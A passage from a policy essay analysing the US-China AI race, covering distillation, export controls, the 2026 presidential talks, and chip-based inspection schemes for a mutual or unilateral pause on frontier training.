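Chinese labs have kept up partly through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. This is cheap, but it requires a stronger model to copy. scaling01 found that since about the autumn of 2025 the leading Chinese labs had improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index, despite having fewer chips. Distillation is one possible reason. Another is that followers can use what the leader has already shown to work. Labs may also be training for well-known tests. Nobody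 has measured how much each factor contributes.

The effect of a pause on *r* therefore depends on what the leader stops. If American labs halted training but kept releasing finished models, Chinese labs could keep copying until they had nearly caught up. If the Americans also stopped publishing research and kept their best models private, there would be less to copy and *r* should fall sooner. In either case, a Chinese lab that caught up would have to make further progress on its own, so gaining a six-month lead would probably take longer than closing a six-month gap.

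Chips are the other constraint on China. Aschenbrenner expected electricity to be a tighter constraint than chips, but for China the reverse has so far been closer to the truth. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper published in May, lists abundant cheap energy among China's strengths but cites an analysis projecting that Huawei will produce only 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. Aschenbrenner was closer to right about copying, although the copying that American companies now complain about most is distillation, which requires only access to a model, not stolen weights.

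A lab that is short of chips can still build one very good model. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) explains that export controls affect a whole industry more than any single training run. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* says that China had the roughly 100,000 chips needed to match a leading American training run, and perhaps several times that many, but that a frontier model in 2030 may need millions. A country with fewer chips can also run fewer copies of a model, which would matter a great deal in an intelligence explosion, where the copies do the research. The AI Futures Project relies on this in its scenario, where China steals American secrets and model weights but never quite closes the gap.

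Chinese companies had been getting around the controls by renting Nvidia chips in data centres abroad. On 19 November 2026 a US rule took effect that requires licences for such access to large amounts of computing power. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) gives the first evidence of the rule's possible effects, citing unnamed people familiar with the companies. Moonshot normally leaves six months between major releases and expects the gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship model in November, but better American defences against distillation helped delay it, and the new rule could push it into 2027.

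If each release is as big a step as before, a doubling of the interval is the same as *r* = 0.5. That assumption is very uncertain. Labs short of chips have a strong reason to get more out of each one, and in the same week Z.ai released a smaller model that it says matches others three or four times the size. Moonshot may also find other computing power. But if the estimate held for all Chinese labs, American labs could work at half speed indefinitely without losing any of their lead, because both sides would have slowed equally. So the claim that any slowdown loses the race is too strong, even if there is no agreement and China never chooses to slow down.

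The same arithmetic can be used to check Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028. In one, Washington closes the loopholes in its export controls and disrupts distillation, and America gets a lead of 12 to 24 months. In the other, Washington does nothing, and Chinese labs catch up or even overtake. If America leads by six months in December 2026 and continues at full speed while China runs at half speed, the lead would grow to 12 months by the end of 2027 and 18 by the end of 2028. A 24-month lead by then would require China to run at about a quarter of its normal speed for two years. The lower half of Anthropic's range therefore looks possible if the November measures work as well as Moonshot fears, but the top looks optimistic. Anthropic's scenarios also call for some caution because it competes with the companies it wants Washington to restrict.

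The United States could keep a lead built this way in reserve, but if it used the whole lead to go faster, it would have no more time for safety than before.

### Is China racing to superintelligence?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, argues that the story of a race to superintelligence is mostly American. Rendall and colleagues cite his work with three co-authors on technology companies as "power brokers" in the supposed race. Americans telling the story include the congressional commission that wanted a Manhattan Project, the president, who says that whoever wins AI wins, and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, who in August 2026 called for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Some of the people telling the story also gain from it, since they can use it to argue for lighter rules and more public support for their companies.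 Ó hÉigeartaigh sees little sign of a matching national push in China, and Rendall and colleagues agree that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence".

In *A Costly Illusion of Control*, published in The Cairo Review, the Chinese technology policy analyst Paul Triolo describes US officials who feared that China might reach AGI first and gain advantages that nobody had specified. They decided to help American companies pursue AGI while slowing China down, starting with the export controls of October 2022. The controls came a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when there was not yet much of a Chinese effort to build frontier models.

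China's actions fit this account fairly well. Beijing's AI+ Initiative aims to spread AI through the economy and the state, with particular attention to robots. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, describes a strategy of giving models away or selling them cheaply so that many people use and improve them. By March, developers had built more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models. A government that expected a decisive advantage from its best model would be unwise to let companies publish the weights, since anyone, including the Pentagon, could then download them.

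There is also evidence that China is racing. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has said that his company's goal is AGI, and Eddie Wu, who runs Alibaba, said in 2025 that AGI was only a step towards superintelligence. The state has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and chips, by Anthropic's account, and the Chinese army already uses DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Anthropic also notes that Chinese labs have begun to keep their best models to themselves, which weakens the point about open weights. American spending on AI is 23 times China's on one count, but spending is a poor guide to intentions, and The Next Web (2026) warns that the ratio may overstate the difference.

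Much of this is evidence of competition in AI generally. A country can want the best factory robots, the most popular chatbots and better drones without trying to build something that would overpower every rival. The statements by Liang and Wu are evidence of a larger ambition, but it is the ambition of companies, and OpenAI had the same one for years before the US government took any interest. There seems to be no state project on the scale Aschenbrenner feared, with the country's chips gathered in one place for one purpose, though such a project might be secret.

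China may also be holding back only because it has to. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes the country's focus on other kinds of progress partly to Beijing's priorities and partly to the constraints on its industry. If the chip shortage explains most of that focus, China could start racing as soon as it had enough chips. Its restraint would then be a result of the export controls, so citing that restraint as a reason to drop the controls would be a mistake.

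Whether Beijing wants superintelligence matters less for a unilateral pause than either side suggests, because Moonshot and Z.ai would keep improving their models for commercial reasons and could erase a six-month American lead without any government order. China's intentions matter much more for what happens after that. If Chinese companies caught up and kept selling chatbots, America would have a commercial problem. The danger Aschenbrenner described is that the Chinese state would catch up and then put all its resources into an intelligence explosion, and the case for expecting that is weaker.

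It could become stronger, because China's intentions depend partly on what America does. Rendall and colleagues worry that Washington will provoke the race that it says is already under way. If American leaders announce that they want unchallenged dominance and that the winner takes everything, a cautious Chinese leader has to plan for the possibility that they mean it. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, one Chinese cybersecurity analyst wrote that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had mounted a Gatling gun. That reaction could plausibly lead to a request for more funding.

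China's ambition isn't only a response to the United States. Beijing launched its Made in China 2025 plan and its national chip fund years before the American export controls. But those plans were for industry and self-sufficiency, and a Chinese crash programme for superintelligence would be new. The United States has some influence over whether that happens, so treating a race as inevitable could be a serious mistake.

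## Would China accept limits, and could they be checked?

The Chinese government has often said that people must stay in control of AI, and in 2026 it agreed to discuss the risks with the US government. It has not agreed to any limit on how capable its companies' models may become.

China's declarations are the weakest evidence of what limits it would accept, because it gives up almost nothing by making them. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, China called for AI to stay under human control, but also opposed exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development. Its Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 proposes that countries test AI systems for risks, manage them according to how dangerous they are, and share information about threats. Much of the plan is about building more AI, through new data centres, open-source models and help for poorer countries,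 and it sets no limit on training or capabilities.

China's domestic rules are better evidence, because Beijing enforces them against its own companies. Since August 2023, companies whose generative AI could influence public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. The rules exempt research and development that a company does not offer to the public, so they don't limit how powerful a model a lab can train. But they show that the government can stop a product it dislikes, so if China's leaders signed a limit on training, they could probably impose it on Moonshot or DeepSeek. A secret military project would be harder to rule out, since the government would be policing itself.

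### What the two presidents agreed in 2026

Talks go further, because they commit Beijing to dealing with the country it distrusts most on this subject. Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists AI seventh of eight items. The White House's version, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is nearly identical. The accounts of the next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, differ much more.

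| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| **September: the talks** | A "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits | An "AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits |
| **September: next exchange** | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| **September: incidents** | A bilateral communication channel | The same |
| **November: result** | Humans take part in military decisions that use AI | The two countries should coordinate on safety risks and keep AI under human control |

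*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said the two leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". The Chinese ministry, however, kept writing "AI". The difference is minor, but a treaty that capped capabilities would need far more precise definitions than either term provides.

The difference between the American and Chinese accounts in November matters more. In an interview in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, then that it should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and later that no major operation should start without a human. The first version would cover a drone choosing a target, but the other two might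 not. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, includes Xi's remark about human control but does not mention military decisions.

In November 2024, Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their published accounts. The Shenzhen pledge goes further, but the evidence that China made it is weaker. Neither side has explained how the pledge would work, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Even if both armies kept the pledge, it would not slow the development of AI.

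It is also unclear whether the promised November dialogue took place as a separate meeting. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that, according to China's commerce ministry, the two sides held a first AI dialogue during trade talks in September. Bessent expected the Shenzhen summit to continue it. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) says he wanted the two governments to compare their methods for testing advanced models before release. The day before the summit began, the governments had not announced a separate date, and China had not publicly listed testing as a topic, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Neither Xinhua's account of the summit nor Bessent's interview afterwards mentions a separate session or an exchange about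 testing. The November dialogue may have been the presidents' conversation itself.

BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes a broader result. But BigGo is a news aggregator, and neither Xinhua nor Bessent mentions an agreement in those terms, so relying on the article would be unwise.

The incident channel is the most practical result so far, but neither government has said publicly who will staff it, which incidents count, or what should happen after an alert. EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche, who warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. A working channel would reduce that danger. It would help much less with enforcing a pause, because each government would report only what it chose to.

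### What Beijing has refused

Beijing's reaction to Amodei's September call for pacing is the main evidence that China would refuse a limit. TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* reports that foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and malicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance, and that Beijing compared the call to something from a "Cold War playbook". Chinese state-backed media treated it as a trick to give America the advantage, while Trump called fears of extinction a "sick conspiracy" to give China the advantage. Each government thought a slowdown would help the other, but within two weeks they had agreed to hold talks.

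Beijing was responding to a particular proposal by Amodei, who in the same essay called a Chinese lead a grave danger to the world and wanted export controls to widen the American lead. A Chinese official could reject all of that as containment and still accept an equal limit on both countries.

There is no public sign that Washington has offered Beijing a mutual cap. In September Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue involves no commitment to slow down. So Beijing has rejected an American plan to pace AI, but the public record doesn't show whether it would reject a mutual cap.

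China might well reject a pause. If both countries stopped today, China would remain about six months behind the United States and have far fewer chips. In the game-theory model by Roussel and colleagues, the country that is behind has a strong reason to continue even while the leader pauses. China would also have reason to doubt American promises, since Trump withdrew from the nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018.

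On the other hand, if Chinese leaders expect to lose an all-out race because they are short of chips, a mutual halt would be better for them than American superintelligence. They would probably ask for something in return, most obviously easier access to chips, which would be hard to negotiate. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved at the summit, and Washington had tightened its controls that same week. But under a treaty, the United States might be able to sell China chips on condition that they went only to data centres open to inspectors.

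China might agree to limits, but the evidence gives no reason to expect that soon. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) cites analysts who thought the September summit was useful because it set up working groups, though it produced no major breakthrough. Those groups could at least find out what Beijing would want in return for accepting limits.

### How inspectors could check a limit

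In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues published a draft agreement that is one of the most detailed plans for a mutual halt. It would limit the number of calculations used to train a model, because training a powerful model with current methods takes a great many chips, and inspectors can count chips more easily than they can measure how capable a model is.

The draft would ban any training run above 10^24 operations, a limit far below what frontier models need. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would be legal, but developers would have to declare them and accept monitoring. The draft would separately cap post-training, the further training that turns a raw model into a useful one, at 10^23 operations. People could keep using existing models.

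To enforce the caps, the parties would track chips from the factory onwards. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to be in a declared site open to monitoring. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second, and training might achieve 40% of that, so a cluster at the limit would take about five years to reach the cap of 10^24 operations. A secret run of 10^26 operations, a hundred times the cap, would take 10,000 H100s more than nine months.

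Inspectors at a declared site could compare the chips with factory records, seal them against tampering, and measure how much power they use. They could also rerun a sample of the declared calculations to check that the results match. They would find it harder to tell whether a chip was training a new model or answering users' questions, since both use a lot of power. Ordinary training needs very fast connections between chips, so limiting those connections would help. But some newer training methods have a model produce huge numbers of answers and learn from the best ones, and most of that work looks like normal use.

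The larger problem is chips that inspectors don't know about. Ten thousand H100s need a little over ten megawatts, which a large factory could plausibly use, so satellite images might not distinguish a data center from a factory. Future production is fairly easy to track because only a few companies can make advanced chips. Existing chips are harder to trace, partly because smugglers have brought some Nvidia chips into China in breach of export controls, and the owners of those chips have good reason to hide them. An agreement would probably need to offer amnesty to anyone who declared them.

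Inspectors also can't see improvements in training methods. A small team might find a way to train a model with a tenth of the calculations, and the cap would then allow ten times as much progress. Scher and colleagues would therefore ban research that makes training more efficient, and rely on whistleblowers, intelligence agencies and short-notice inspections to enforce the ban. This is the least reliable part of their plan, since the research may need only a few people and a modest number of chips.

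Inspectors inside data centres could learn either country's military or commercial secrets, so the governments would need equipment that both trusted to show whether a site was complying without revealing anything else. It would be sensible to test this equipment at a few commercial sites before relying on it to verify a pause.

### Why a long pause gets harder to keep

Even good inspections could become inadequate over time. *Agreements Have a Clock* finds that if computing power keeps growing during a pause, a secret programme needs less time to pass the frozen frontier. The draft agreement would have this problem if factories kept making chips, even if the new chips went to monitored sites, because a government that later decided to cheat would have more chips to divert.

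Some illustrative numbers, not taken from that work, show how large the effect could be. Suppose a country could secretly divert 5% of its chips and would need 12 months to train a model better than any that existed when the pause began. The first column of results assumes that its stock of chips doubles every year. The second also assumes that each year secret research halves the calculations needed.

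| Years into the pause | Time needed if only chips improve | Time needed if methods improve too |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 12 months |
| 1 | 6 months | 3 months |
| 2 | 3 months | about 3 weeks |
| 3 | 6 weeks | about 6 days |

Which country passes the old frontier first also depends on how the other country responds. Suppose it has as many chips in total as the cheater, takes four months to discover the cheating, and needs another month to restart its own programme. It can then use all its chips, 20 times as many as the cheater has diverted. If only chips improve, a cheater that begins after one year needs six months to pass the old frontier, and the honest country passes it slightly sooner, after about 5.3 months. A cheater that begins after two years needs only three months and passes it about two months before the honest country.

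This supports Aschenbrenner's worry about breakout. A long pause could become unstable as computing power grows, even if it was safe at first. But the cheater's head start can't be much longer than the time it takes the other side to notice and restart, which is five months in this example. Faster chips don't increase that limit. The cheater would also have to turn its head start into a decisive advantage, and passing the old frontier wouldn't achieve that unless an intelligence explosion were close.

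The design should therefore aim to keep detection and restart faster than breakout. The parties could freeze or reduce the total number of advanced chips, although that would also limit useful AI services. They could lower the training cap as methods improved. Frequent inspections and rewards for whistleblowers would speed up detection. Each country could also keep a reserve of chips and staff, so that it could restart in days rather than a month. The reserve would have to stay under joint monitoring, since it would be just as useful to a cheater.

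Stopping well short of an intelligence explosion would help more than any of these. But if the secret programme already had a frontier model's weights, it could continue training that model and pass the frontier with fewer calculations than the example assumes. So inspectors would need to watch post-training closely from the start.

### Pausing before China agrees

An inspection system would take time to build, and American companies are unlikely to stop while the two governments negotiate. The AI Futures Project would address this with Lifland's plan, in which the United States pauses first and negotiates afterwards.

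The plan is attractive because Chinese officials would find it hard to dismiss an American pause as containment. They could see the leading country giving up something valuable, which speeches about human control cannot show. The pause would also show whether Beijing objected to American dominance or to limits in general. If China responded by declaring its large data centres and letting inspectors into some of them, the case for a mutual halt would become much stronger.

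But Beijing could gain by stalling. Every month of talks would help Chinese companies catch up, so Beijing's negotiators could keep asking reasonable questions about chips and inspections for as long as the Americans were willing to talk. The first treaty limits on American and Soviet nuclear arms took two and a half years to negotiate, far longer than America's lead would probably last.

Lifland's condition for resuming makes this worse, because it requires that the talks have failed and that China's leaders seem set on racing. Chinese companies could catch up while the talks were still going well, without China's leaders deciding anything. Washington would then have lost much of its bargaining power without having clear grounds to resume. Lifland might reply that the extra safety is worth the lost lead, and he could be right if the danger of losing control is as high as he thinks. But that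 is an argument for pausing even if China keeps going, and it won't persuade people who fear Chinese dominance more than losing control of AI.

A time limit would deal with part of the problem. The United States could pause for three months and extend the pause only if China had by then stopped its own large training runs and let inspectors check some of its data centres. During the pause, the United States would keep its export controls in place and its best models private. If China did nothing, a six-month American lead would shrink by about half. But a short pause is a weaker signal than an open-ended one, and Beijing might wait for it to end.
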